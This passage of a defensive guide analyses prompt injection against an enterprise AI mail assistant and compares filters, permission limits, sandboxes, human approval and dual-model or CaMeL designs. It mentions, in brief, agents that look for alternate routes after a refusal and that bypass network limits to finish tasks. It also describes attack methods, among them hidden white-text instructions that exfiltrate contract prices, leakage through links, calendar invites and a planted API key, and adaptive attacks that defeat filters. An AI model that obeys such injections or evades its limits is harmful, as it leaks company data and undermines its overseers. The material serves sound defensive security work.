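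The test conditions therefore favoured the attacker, as Nasr and colleagues intended. Following the usual convention in security research, they assumed that the attacker knows the design and has ample computing power, and they asked whether each defence could be broken at all. Their 90% does not predict how many of the ten injections reaching the mail assistant each day will get past its filter.

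The researchers also ran a contest in which more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes. The contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls but didn't know whether a defence was in place. Together they beat every challenge. On the 29 scenarios that both the contestants and the automated search attempted, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69%. Keeping a filter's score secret is therefore not enough to protect the filter.

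Most individual submissions failed, however. With Prompt Guard in place, between 1.0% and 23.8% succeeded, depending on the main model. For five of the six models, this share was higher with the filter than without it. This is probably because contestants chose which challenges to attempt and had an incentive to resubmit shorter versions of texts that already worked, so these shares are a poor measure of the filter's effect.

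### Why persistence matters

Suppose each attempt has a probability $p$ of succeeding, and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability $1-p$, and $k$ attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The probability of at least one success is therefore

$$P = 1-(1-p)^k$$

The AI developer Anthropic measured a 1% success rate for an adaptive attacker, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes as a meaningful risk. The risk is meaningful because, by the formula with $p = 0.01$, the attacker has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts.

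A filter that stops nine attempts in ten lowers $p$ to 0.1% and the probability of success over 200 attempts to 18%. But if the attacker sends 2,000 emails, that probability rises again to about 86%. So if the attempts are independent, the attacker has to send ten times as many emails for the same chance of success.

Real attempts are not independent, and measured success usually grows more slowly than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan in which strong attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. The formula would give 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The gap was wider in coding tests of the same model. CoderLegion's *Hardening the Agentic Perimeter* reports 0.7% for one attempt and 17.5%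 for 200, where the formula would give about 75%.

One reason is that an average hides differences between targets. Suppose that attacks on half of all systems succeed 2% of the time, and attacks on the other half never do. The average is 1%, but after 200 attempts on each system, the attacker has broken into about 49% of them, not the 87% expected if every attempt had a 1% chance of success. A company that doesn't know which half its assistant is in still has reason to worry.

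Repeating the same attack also raises the attacker's chance of success by less than the formula assumes. A classifier gives identical text an identical score, so 200 copies of one email count as one attempt to get past it. The attacker has to vary the message in ways that change its score.

Learning has the opposite effect, because an attacker who improves with each failure has a higher $p$ on later attempts. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* describes tests of 15 models with single prompts and with conversations in which the attacker could adjust. Attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.7% of the time with single prompts and 24.7% of the time in conversations. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 3.6% and 16.2%. Three Amazon models were more vulnerable to single prompts than to conversations. The tests also used direct attacks,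 and an outsider who emails the mail assistant can't converse with it as freely. But if the assistant replies automatically, the attacker can learn from each reply.

An attacker who keeps trying also leaves evidence. If the filter detects 90% of attempts, an attacker who sends 200 emails sets off about 180 alarms. Spread over 20 days, that is nine a day, which reviewers could easily overlook among the 500 daily false alarms from a filter with a 0.5% false positive rate. The company would be more likely to notice the attack if its software grouped alarms by sender or similar wording.

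### How many real attackers adapt

Google's April 2026 study of archived web pages is still the best public evidence on real attackers. Google found mostly pranks and a few crude attacks. It found no significant number of injections that used the more advanced methods security researchers had published in 2025, which suggests that most attackers make little effort.

However, the study could easily have missed adaptive attackers. Anyone who has worked to get past filters will have avoided the well-known phrases that Google searched for. The archive also leaves out most social media, and an attacker who wants one company's contract prices would email the injection rather than publish it on a website.

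Google expects attacks to grow in number and sophistication because AI systems have become more valuable targets and attackers can now automate their work. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint published its own evidence of real attacks in the same week.

A few attackers already target the detector. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the company found scripts on its platform containing hidden instructions meant to manipulate its AI-based detection systems. A company that uses an LLM judge as its filter should expect the same, since the judge also reads the attacker's text. In 2025, the EchoLeak vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot showed that an attack could get past a filter in a widely deployed product. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026)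 cites EchoLeak as a case of data theft without any action by the user.

Even a small share of adaptive attackers can account for most of the injections that get through. Suppose nine of the mail assistant's ten daily injections are copied and one comes from an adaptive attacker, and the filter stops 95% of the copied ones but only 10% of the adaptive ones. On average, 0.45 copied and 0.9 adaptive injections reach the model each day. The filter stops 86.5% of injections overall, but two thirds of those it misses come from adaptive attackers, who are also the most likely to fool the model. These detection rates are invented, and nobody has good data on the true mix of copied and adaptive injections in email.

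### What filters do well

Nasr and colleagues call filters a "useful—but limited" part of a broader defence because filters are fairly easy to deploy and stop some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. If Google's findings also hold for email, most of the attacks the mail assistant receives today are unsophisticated or opportunistic.

Filters can also warn a company that somebody is targeting it. A filter on incoming mail can raise an alarm even when the model would have ignored the injection. A rule that blocks outgoing mail to strangers produces a record only after the model has tried to send something, when the injection has already influenced the model.

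Each alarm can record the sender, the time and the exact text. An investigator can use these to search other mailboxes for the same message, including copies that arrived before the alarm. The company can also set a lower threshold for logging than for blocking. This gives investigators more messages to examine without blocking more mail, though the logs will contain a lot of harmless text.

### How well current models resist without a filter

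A filter can prevent harm only from attacks that would have worked on the main model. Far fewer attacks work on the strongest models of 2026 than on the models of 2025, at least in their developers' tests.

Much of the evidence comes from system cards, the documents in which developers report tests of a new model. In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, Schneier (2026) quotes the card for Claude Opus 5, released in July. On a benchmark of indirect injections, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 0.2% of the time on one attempt and 2.0% within 15. The figures for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, were 0.5% and 5.5%. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

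The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) says that the benchmark contains 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios. The list is demanding but fixed, so an attacker who worked specifically on Opus 5 might do better. According to TechFeed, a Japanese news site, Anthropic helped develop the benchmark with Gray Swan and the British and American government AI institutes. It replaced an older benchmark on which Claude models had scored almost perfectly.

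The newest models continue the trend. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test it includes. According to Cross, OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections but 97.13% of indirect ones. The lower figure is the relevant one for the mail assistant, and it means nearly 3% of the indirect attacks in that test worked.

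A company that processes 100,000 items a day may prefer a cheaper model. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's larger models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. On the separate Gray Swan benchmark, Haiku 5.5 was less resistant than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, mostly because of attacks on graphical computer use, which the mail assistant doesn't need.

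Automated attackers have also improved. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) describes GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trains to find injections. GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while human testers succeeded in only a small share of them. OpenAI then trained its newer models on GPT-Red's attacks, and GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. However, this figure measures resistance to an attacker that the model has trained against. Nasr and colleagues broke several defences that had looked strong in tests of this kind.

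OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) says the company's latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests, so their scores are too close to perfect to reveal the remaining weaknesses. Harder tests still find weaknesses. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of realistic office work, claims successful attacks on leading models from every provider. PromptArmor is a security vendor and benefits from such findings, but no developer claims its model is immune.

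### What a filter adds to a resistant model

A fixed list of attacks reveals little about a filter when the main model already resists them, as Nasr and colleagues' results with GPT-5 Mini illustrate. The fixed attack never succeeded against this model, even without a filter, so no filter could improve the result. The adaptive search succeeded in 75% of cases without a filter, 75% with Prompt Guard, 81% with Protect AI, 56% with Model Armor and 49% with PIGuard. Prompt Guard and Protect AI therefore gave no measurable protection, and PIGuard again prevented the agent from completing many of its ordinary tasks.

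Anthropic's safeguards have done better in its own tests. In its browser product, they include detectors that check what the model reads and a separate classifier that reviews risky actions before they run. The next table shows attack success with and without such safeguards.

| Model and test | Without safeguards | With safeguards | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, browser, older safeguards | 8.0% | 7.6% | Anthropic |
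| Opus 4.5, browser, improved safeguards | 8.0% | 1.4% | Anthropic |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, within 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.8, coding, one attempt | 7.03% | 2.09% | VentureBeat |
| Opus 5, browser | 3.70% | 0% | The Space Lab |

The rows measure different things and can't be compared, but each shows the effect of the safeguards. The older browser safeguards prevented only one in twenty of the successful attacks on Opus 4.5, while the improved ones prevented more than four in five. A good filter can therefore be worth having, even against an attacker who adapts. The row for Opus 4.6 shows that repeated attempts can also get past a model and its safeguards combined.

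The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* describes Opus 5 as nearly immune in Anthropic's own software. But the attack success rate of zero comes from 129 scenarios, so the true rate could still be above 2%. A company that builds its own mail assistant on a rented model can't assume it gets the safeguards in Anthropic's browser product. If it uses a downloaded classifier instead, its results might be closer to those of Nasr and colleagues.

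For the mail assistant, the number of attacks a filter prevents depends on the model. If the model follows 3% of injections, ten injections a day lead to about 110 successful attacks a year, and a filter that stops 90% of them prevents 99. If the model follows only 0.2%, about seven attacks a year succeed without the filter, and the filter prevents six or seven of them. The filter raises just as many false alarms with either model.

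Both estimates assume that the filter is equally good at catching attacks the model would obey and attacks it would ignore. But the crude injections that a filter catches most easily are often the ones a modern model ignores anyway. A filter that detects 90% of all injections may therefore stop well under 90% of the ones that would have succeeded. To measure how much the filter protects its system, the company would have to run the same attacks with and without it and count how many achieve the attacker's goal each time.

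## Limiting what the system may do

A filter that stops 90% of attacks could still let about 11 a year succeed against the mail assistant. Containment is designed on the assumption that the model has already followed the injected text. The model still reads everything and chooses the next step, but ordinary software controls which tool calls run and what they can access.

### Whose permissions the assistant has

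An assistant shouldn't be able to read files that the employee it acts for can't open in the normal application. The easiest way to build the mail assistant is to give it one account that can read the whole file store, and to instruct the model in the system prompt to show employees only what they are cleared to see. An injected email can make the model ignore that instruction. In September 2026, Gee Rittenhouse of the cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, published guidance against this design. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports that they want the search itself to run with the user's permissions, so that software removes forbidden results before they reach the model.

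Limiting the assistant to the employee's own access lowers the average damage $L$ and leaves the probability $p$ unchanged. An email to a warehouse clerk can no longer extract the takeover plan, but an email to a purchasing manager can still extract the contract prices, because the manager is allowed to read them. The company can also give the assistant less access than the employee has. AWS describes temporary credentials that narrow an agent's permissions further, with a separate set for each tool.

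To build this, developers have to pass the employee's identity to every search. If the assistant uses its own index of the files, they also have to keep the index's copy of the permissions up to date. Otherwise, an employee who loses access to a folder in the morning could still get its contents from the assistant in the afternoon.

### Checking each tool call

Permission to use the mailbox doesn't determine which emails the assistant may send. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) says more generally that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions are authorised. A default-deny policy lists the permitted tool calls, and software checks every call against the list and refuses any that isn't on it. Rittenhouse and Johnson call this the most critical architectural pattern for securing agents. AWS applies such rules at a gateway between the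 agent and its tools, outside the model's reasoning loop, so a prompt injection in an email can't change them.

For the mail assistant, the policy could be short:

- Search only folders that the current employee can open.
- Reply only to the sender of the email that the employee selected.
- Send at most 20 replies an hour for each employee.
- Refuse everything else.

The hourly limit would slow an injection that tries to spread by emailing itself to other people. The software company Red Hat also recommends that tools accept only typed parameters, which here means the recipient field takes only one address.

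Such checks need no model, so they take almost no compute to run. The effort goes into maintaining them, because a new tool doesn't work until somebody writes a rule for it. A hurried developer may write a rule that is too broad.

A policy of this kind can't detect a harmful use of a permitted call. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals. An injected note makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send it to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so the request passes every check. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than they were asked. Agents also look for another route after a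 refusal. If the mail assistant can't email a stranger but can send one a calendar invitation, it could put the prices in the invitation.

### Sandboxes, credentials and fixed destinations

In a sandbox, the operating system limits which files a program can access and which servers it can reach. Sandboxes matter most for agents that run commands, such as Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a sandbox that lets commands change files only in the project folder and sends all network traffic through a proxy that allows only approved domains. Anthropic says both limits are needed, because a hijacked agent could send out the developer's login keys over an open network or use unrestricted file access to escape the sandbox and reach the network.

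In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code that told it to read cloud credentials and send them to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. A filter had little to detect, since the request came from the user. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* concludes that only limits on file access and outgoing traffic work in such a case.

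The mail assistant doesn't run commands, so a sandbox would mainly isolate the software that opens attachments. It wouldn't protect the contract prices, which leave through a tool the assistant is supposed to use.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", because each new capability needs configuring. Stronger isolation caused other problems in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work. The whole agent first ran inside a virtual machine, and any failure during start-up made the product unusable. The developers later moved the agent's main loop outside and left only code execution inside. Customers' security software still can't inspect the virtual machine, so administrators have to retrieve event logs afterwards instead of monitoring it live.

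Passwords and access tokens need separate protection. With credential isolation, the agent asks for an action, and a separate process adds the credential and returns only the result. For example, when the cloud version of Claude Code uses the version-control program Git, a proxy checks the branch and the repository, then attaches the real token. In the mail assistant, an attacker can't steal the mailbox token and log in later from another computer, but can still misuse the mailbox through the assistant while the session lasts.

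The Sophos article in SC Media describes another gap in a general-purpose proxy. If the model writes the web request itself, an injection can make it address the request to the attacker's server, and the proxy will attach the credential. The article proposes a sealed tool, for which developers fix the destination in advance and the model supplies only a few parameters. The author found no single project that provides the whole design, so a company would have to build part of it and write a fixed format for every tool.

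### Closing the other ways out

The company can prevent theft through image links, which needs no tool call, by making the display software refuse to load remote images in the assistant's output. Ordinary links need similar treatment because the employee might click one. For a hypothetical AI travel agent, Meta suggests opening only addresses that a trusted source returned, never ones that the agent constructed, which prevents the agent from appending stolen text to an address.

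These blocks take little work to build, but employees lose some useful pictures and links, and someone has to maintain the list of trusted sources. Data could also leak through any destination that remains open. Anthropic's documentation warns that a sandbox with any outgoing network access can leak whatever the agent can read.

### When fixed rules are too rigid

Fixed rules suit the mail assistant because it repeats the same few tasks, but a coding agent may need to install a package for one task and edit a system file for the next. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) evaluates a system for work that fixed rules can't anticipate. The system intercepts system calls, which are the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or use the network. A list of 60 rules allows common harmless requests. An LLM judges whether each remaining request is necessary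 and safe, given the user's task and the current tool call. The software reuses earlier verdicts, so the LLM made only 7.8 of the 28,167 decisions in an average task.

In the test, an agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna had to fix real software bugs while an attacker tried to make it do damage. The 340 attacks paired each of 85 goals with each of four routes: an injected instruction, a malicious tool, a planted script and a poisoned code repository.

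| | No defence | AgentBouncer | Fixed rules only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that took effect | 99.41% | 10.59% | 0% |
| Bugs fixed, no attack | 71.47% | 72.94% | 8.24% |

When the LLM was switched off and everything outside the 60 rules was forbidden, the agent was perfectly safe but nearly useless. The same comparison included AgentSpec, which used looser hand-written rules. It made about a quarter of harmless tool calls fail, partly because it refused every use of Python, and 28.82% of attacks still succeeded.

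AgentBouncer added 38% to the model fees, or $0.0036 per task, and 79% to the running time, from 60 to 108 seconds. That is tolerable for an agent that works unattended. But the defence is probabilistic again, because an LLM makes the difficult decisions. This LLM never receives tool outputs, which makes it harder to manipulate, but it reads the agent's explanation of each tool call, which an injection can influence. The attacks were a fixed list, so the 10.59% is weak evidence of how the defence would perform against an attacker who adapts to the LLM's judgements.

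Joos and Pradel accept that fixed rules may be enough for tasks with a known pattern, and the mail assistant's tasks fit that description well. A judge that checked only outgoing mail would also be cheap. AgentBouncer averages $0.00048 and 3.3 seconds per decision, so if the assistant sends 2,000 replies a day to outsiders, checking them at that rate would cost about $1 a day.

### What still gets through in the mail assistant

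If an employee asks the assistant to deal with the fake supplier's email, which contains the hidden request for contract prices, the result depends on which rule the company has chosen.

| Rule | Prices reach the attacker | Phishing mail to colleagues | False summary for the employee | What employees lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply only to the sender | Possible | Blocked | Possible | Forwarding and new emails |
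| Send only to colleagues and approved addresses | Blocked, unless the attacker controls an approved address | Possible | Possible | Replies to new contacts |
| No file search while handling outside mail | Blocked, unless the prices are already in the email thread | Possible | Possible | Replies that need a file |
| Reply only to the sender, and no file search | Blocked, unless the prices are already in the email thread | Blocked | Possible | All replies that need a file, forwarding and new emails |

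Allowing the assistant to reply only to the sender stops it from writing to third parties, but doesn't stop this attack, because the attacker is the sender. The software has to use an address that the mail server has verified, since an email can name a different address for replies.

The software enforces the ban on file searches by marking the session as soon as an outside email enters it, and the search tool won't run in a marked session. This doesn't help if the session already contains a price list when the assistant opens the attacker's email, because the injection can exploit the list without a search. The software should therefore start a new session, with an empty input, before it opens outside mail. More refined policies label individual pieces of data instead of whole sessions, which allows some of the tasks that the ban would otherwise block.

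Those losses could be large. If 600 of the 2,000 daily replies need a file and an employee takes three minutes to find each one, the ban adds 30 hours of work a day. That is more than the 25 hours a day needed to review alarms from a filter with a 0.5% false positive rate.

Even with both restrictions, an injection could make the assistant accept a price increase or confirm an order, because either takes only a reply to the sender. The company would need a separate rule for such commitments, which software can't easily recognise in ordinary prose.

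### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's Agents Rule of Two turns this kind of choice into a general test. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three shouldn't run autonomously. It needs human approval or some other reliable check.

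Meta applies the rule to its hypothetical mail assistant in three ways. The first version reads mail only from trusted senders (B and C). The second works without any sensitive data, for instance in a test environment (A and C). The third sends mail only to trusted recipients or after a human has checked the draft (A and B). For the company, only the third comes close to the product it wanted, because the first can't answer new suppliers and the second is useless without sensitive data.

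Many useful products have the same problem. A support agent reads customers' messages, looks up their accounts and issues refunds. A coding agent reads public bug reports, has access to private code and publishes changes. Meta concedes that the rule is a poor fit for some sought-after uses, such as background processes where human approval would be disruptive or ineffective.

One solution is to change an agent's properties partway through a session. In Meta's example, an agent starts with internet access and no private data, then permanently loses the ability to communicate when it needs internal systems. The mail assistant could similarly start with the supplier's email and no file access. When the employee asked for a file, the software would allow the search and disable sending for the rest of the session. The assistant could still write the reply, but the employee would have to send it.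 The assistant would keep most of its function, provided the employee reads the draft.

The rule also depends on classifying inputs correctly. The company's file store contains suppliers' documents, so an assistant that searches it is processing untrustworthy input even if it never opens an email. Anthropic also warns that an injection saved in an agent's memory will load again each time the agent starts. If the mail assistant keeps notes on suppliers, an injected note could reappear in a session where the assistant can both access files and send email. Meta acknowledges that the rule isn't meant to prevent less serious outcomes, such as false summaries.

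### How well people approve actions

The Rule of Two falls back on human approval, so its protection depends heavily on how carefully people review what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. This figure alone is weak evidence of careless review, because most prompts probably concern safe commands. Anthropic therefore also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, each tester saw one prompt replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

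Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most prompts with a classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had less to lose than developers working on their own code. But reports from users are consistent with the figures. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported cases of agents mishandling files. In 80 of the reports, the actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt gave users too little information to judge the action.

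People did better in two smaller studies. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email and travel tasks. Those who had to approve each action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task. The study involved no attacker, and some of these actions looked helpful, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight.

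Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers whether to approve safe and unsafe requests. With a conventional prompt, participants approved 55.0% of the unsafe ones. A fuller display quoted the user's original restriction, listed the exact action and stated its combined effect, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. With this display, participants approved only 24.2% of unsafe requests. However, the median decision time rose from 16.3 to 33.2 seconds, and approval of safe requests fell from 91.7% to 85.8%. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The results were too uncertain to confirm that organising this information by consequence worked better than a plain log of the same facts.

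Bad requests made up 7 of 18 actions in Yan's study and half of all requests in the other, but they would be much rarer in the mail assistant. Even if each of the roughly 110 successful attacks a year expected without a filter produced a harmful reply, only one reply in 6,600 would be harmful. If employees refused harmful replies at the same rate as Anthropic's testers, about 95 of the 110 would still be sent. Reviewing all 2,000 daily replies with the fuller display would take about 18 hours a day, although some employees would want to read the drafts anyway.

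It makes sense to ask users for approval less often. Anthropic reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts in Claude Code by 84% in its internal use, because commands that stay within the sandbox's limits no longer need approval. This figure doesn't measure how many attacks the sandbox prevents. Fewer prompts may also make people more attentive, but the testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

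Letting users write their own rules in advance worked less well. Yan's participants could set each type of action to "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They received fewer prompts than people who approved every action (10.9 versus 18), but blocked about 20 percentage points less of the unwanted behaviour.

For the mail assistant, the company could require approval only when a reply to an outsider draws on internal files. With 600 such replies a day, employees would spend about five and a half hours in total reviewing the fuller display. Software, not the model, should supply the facts in that display, including the recipient and the files the assistant opened, because a model following injected instructions could describe its email misleadingly.

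### How containment fails

Containment has also failed in practice, often because it was misconfigured. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that automatic approval inside a sandbox works only if the sandbox is configured correctly. That is easy to get wrong. For example, Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts commands, but its file tools and connections to outside tools still run directly on the user's computer. To restrict those too, a team has to run the whole program in a container or virtual machine.

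The order of a program's startup steps can also affect security. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in which Claude Code processed material from a downloaded project before asking whether the user trusted the project. In the most direct case, an attacker's command ran as soon as a developer opened the project.

Other failures involve tools that work as intended. Claude Cowork's network rules had to allow traffic to Anthropic's servers. An attacker placed a file in a user's folder that contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude read the user's other files and uploaded them to that account, and the proxy allowed the upload because Anthropic's domain was on the approved list. Agents have also bypassed network limits in 2026 without an attacker telling them to, sometimes just to finish a task.

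These failures are serious because an attacker who finds an open path can use it repeatedly, but a repair can close that path permanently. Anthropic added a proxy that rejects any key other than the one issued for the current session. An attacker can get past a filter by rewording the injection, but that doesn't work against the proxy's check.

Anthropic also reports that mature components, such as standard virtual machines, held up in its products, while the software it had written around them failed. For the mail assistant, that is a reason to enforce the recipient rule in the company's existing mail server if possible. The team can then test the rule after every update, without using a model, by running a script that tries to send mail to forbidden addresses.

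## Keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans

With recipient rules, sandboxes and approval prompts, the same model still reads the attacker's email and then chooses the next tool call. A stricter design gives these jobs to two different models, or makes the model choose its tool calls before it reads anything from outside. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues set out the minimum needed to stop untrusted text from triggering any consequential action. A model that has read such text must not have tools that could damage or leak data. Its output must not cause harm later either, for example through a link that carries stolen data or an instruction that misleads another model. Willison concludes in his commentary on their paper that developers should assume an attacker who gets text into a model controls everything it then writes, including its tool calls.

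### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns for building agents this way.

| Pattern | How it works | What the product gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model turns a request into one of a fixed set of actions and never reads the results | Any task that requires reading, such as summarising an email |
| Plan-then-execute | The model lists its tool calls before it reads outside data, and software allows no others | Adding a step because of something in an email |
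| Map-reduce | A separate model call without tools processes each document and returns a restricted value, such as yes or no | Passing free text from the documents to the model that acts |
| Dual model | One model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text, while a second reads it but has no tools | Letting the planner react to the wording of an email |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a complete program for the task, and software then runs it on the untrusted data | Handling situations that the program doesn't provide for |
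| Context minimisation | Software deletes the user's request before the model writes the final answer | Fitting the answer to the details of the question |

The action selector is the strictest design. A shop's chatbot could use it to send customers a link to their last order or direct them to the password settings, but it is useless for an assistant that has to read mail.

Plan-then-execute is less restrictive. When an employee asks the model to email today's schedule to the boss, the model first commits to a plan to read the calendar and then email the boss's address. It writes the body of the email after reading the calendar. Before each call, ordinary software compares the call with the plan and stops if the tool or the address has changed. An injection in a calendar entry can therefore change the text of the email but not its recipient.

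A plan gives less protection if it includes powerful tools but doesn't fix their inputs in advance. In another of the paper's examples, an assistant that tidies files commits to using one command that finds files and another that moves them. With just these two commands, an injection could make the assistant find sensitive files and copy them to a public network drive.

Map-reduce restricts what the reading step can pass on. For example, to collect this month's invoices for the accounts department, the software makes a separate model call for each file, and each call can answer only yes or no. Instructions hidden in a malicious file can cause that file to be sent to the accounts department, but they can't change the answer for any other file.

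Context minimisation mainly protects against attacks in the user's own request, so it matters little for the mail assistant. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend combining patterns. For an email and calendar assistant, they consider plan-then-execute, code-then-execute and the dual-model design.

### The dual-model design step by step

Willison proposed the dual-model design in April 2023. He calls its two parts the privileged and the quarantined LLM, but "planner" and "reader" describe their jobs more directly. Both can be copies of the same model, as long as they receive different inputs and only the planner has tools.

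Suppose the fake supplier's email asks about payment of invoice 4471 and hides its request for the contract prices in white text. The employee opens it and types, "Tell them when we paid invoice 4471."

1. The planner receives the employee's request and a list of tools, but not the email. It requests the email that the employee has open. Ordinary software fetches the email, stores it as `$EMAIL` and returns only that name to the planner.
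2. The planner searches the file store for "invoice 4471", using the employee's words. The software stores the result as `$INVOICE`.
3. The planner requests a draft that uses `$INVOICE` to answer the question in `$EMAIL`. The software inserts both texts into the instruction, passes it to the reader and stores the reader's answer as `$DRAFT`.
4. The planner calls the email tool with `$SENDER` as the recipient and `$DRAFT` as the body. The software replaces the names with the stored values and sends the message.

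The reader receives the hidden sentence in step 3 and may follow it. But the reader has only the email and one invoice, and it can't search for the prices. The planner could search for them but never receives the hidden sentence, so the theft fails even if no component detects the attack.

A planner needs careful instructions to work with data it can't read. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) gives its planner a prompt explaining that variables hide untrusted data. The prompt also instructs the planner to decide which variables and data types it needs before using the reader, and never to use the reader for something the planner can do itself. The reader's answers are also treated as untrusted.

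Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect this design to make an email assistant only slightly less useful in most cases, because the assistant shouldn't take new instructions from untrusted data anyway.

### What injected text can still corrupt

The reader wrote the reply to the supplier, so the attacker could have influenced every word of it. The draft might leak the rest of the invoice, perhaps encoded in non-printing characters that the employee wouldn't notice. If the reply went to a colleague instead, it could contain a false request or a new injection aimed at the colleague's own assistant. If the employee had asked only for a summary, that could be false too.

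The company could prevent much of this by keeping the email out of the drafting step. A reader that receives only the invoice can return the payment date, and the software can reject anything that isn't a valid date. The planner then writes the sentence itself, so no text from the attacker enters the reply: "We paid invoice 4471 on `$DATE`." Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest similar templates for summaries of job applicants. However, templates produce stiff replies, and they work only if the planner can specify in advance what kind of answer it needs.

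The number of possible values limits how much an attacker can communicate through such a field. A field with $n$ possible values carries at most

$$\log_2 n \text{ bits}$$

A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information, and a date from the past ten years carries about 12. A name of 30 lower-case letters carries about 141, which is enough for a short instruction. The paper suggests letting a coding agent receive function names from outside documentation if they have at most 30 characters, but Willison wonders whether an attacker could still cause havoc with a name like `run_rm_dash_rf_for_compliance()`, which spells out a Unix command for deleting files.

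A vague request creates a larger problem. Suppose the employee types, "Send them the information they're asking for." This request contains no search terms, so the planner has to get them from the reader. It stores the reader's answer as `$TOPIC` and searches for that. The hidden sentence makes the reader answer "current contract prices". Without departing from the plan, the software then finds the price list, has the reader put the prices in the draft, and sends them to the attacker.

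Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe much the same attack on an example email assistant. The attacker can't change which actions the assistant takes but can change their inputs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two properties. Control flow integrity means that the planner alone determines which calls run, in what order and under what conditions. Data flow security means that untrusted data can't manipulate the inputs to those calls or the values that decide the conditions. The dual-model design guarantees only control flow integrity.

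### How CaMeL checks the data as well

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, introduced CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which also protects the data flow. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) accepts the paper's criticism of his dual-model design and calls CaMeL the first mitigation he has seen whose designers claim strong guarantees.

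In CaMeL, the planner turns the employee's request into a program before any untrusted text arrives. For the vague request, the program might look like this:

```
email = get_open_email()
topic = ask_reader("What information does the sender want?", email)
files = search_files(topic)
reply = ask_reader("Answer the email using the files", email, files)
send_email(recipient=email.sender, body=reply)
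```

The program is in a restricted form of Python, which current models write well. A custom interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs it step by step and keeps track of which values come from which others. It attaches a tag, called a capability, to each value. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that the tag records the value's sources and its permitted readers. For this program, the tags could be as follows:

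| Value | Sources | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| `email` | The outside sender | The employee and the sender |
| `topic` | The reader's answer, based on `email` | The employee and the sender |
| `files` | The internal file store, searched with `topic` | The purchasing department, including the employee |
| `reply` | The reader's answer, based on `email` and `files` | The employee |

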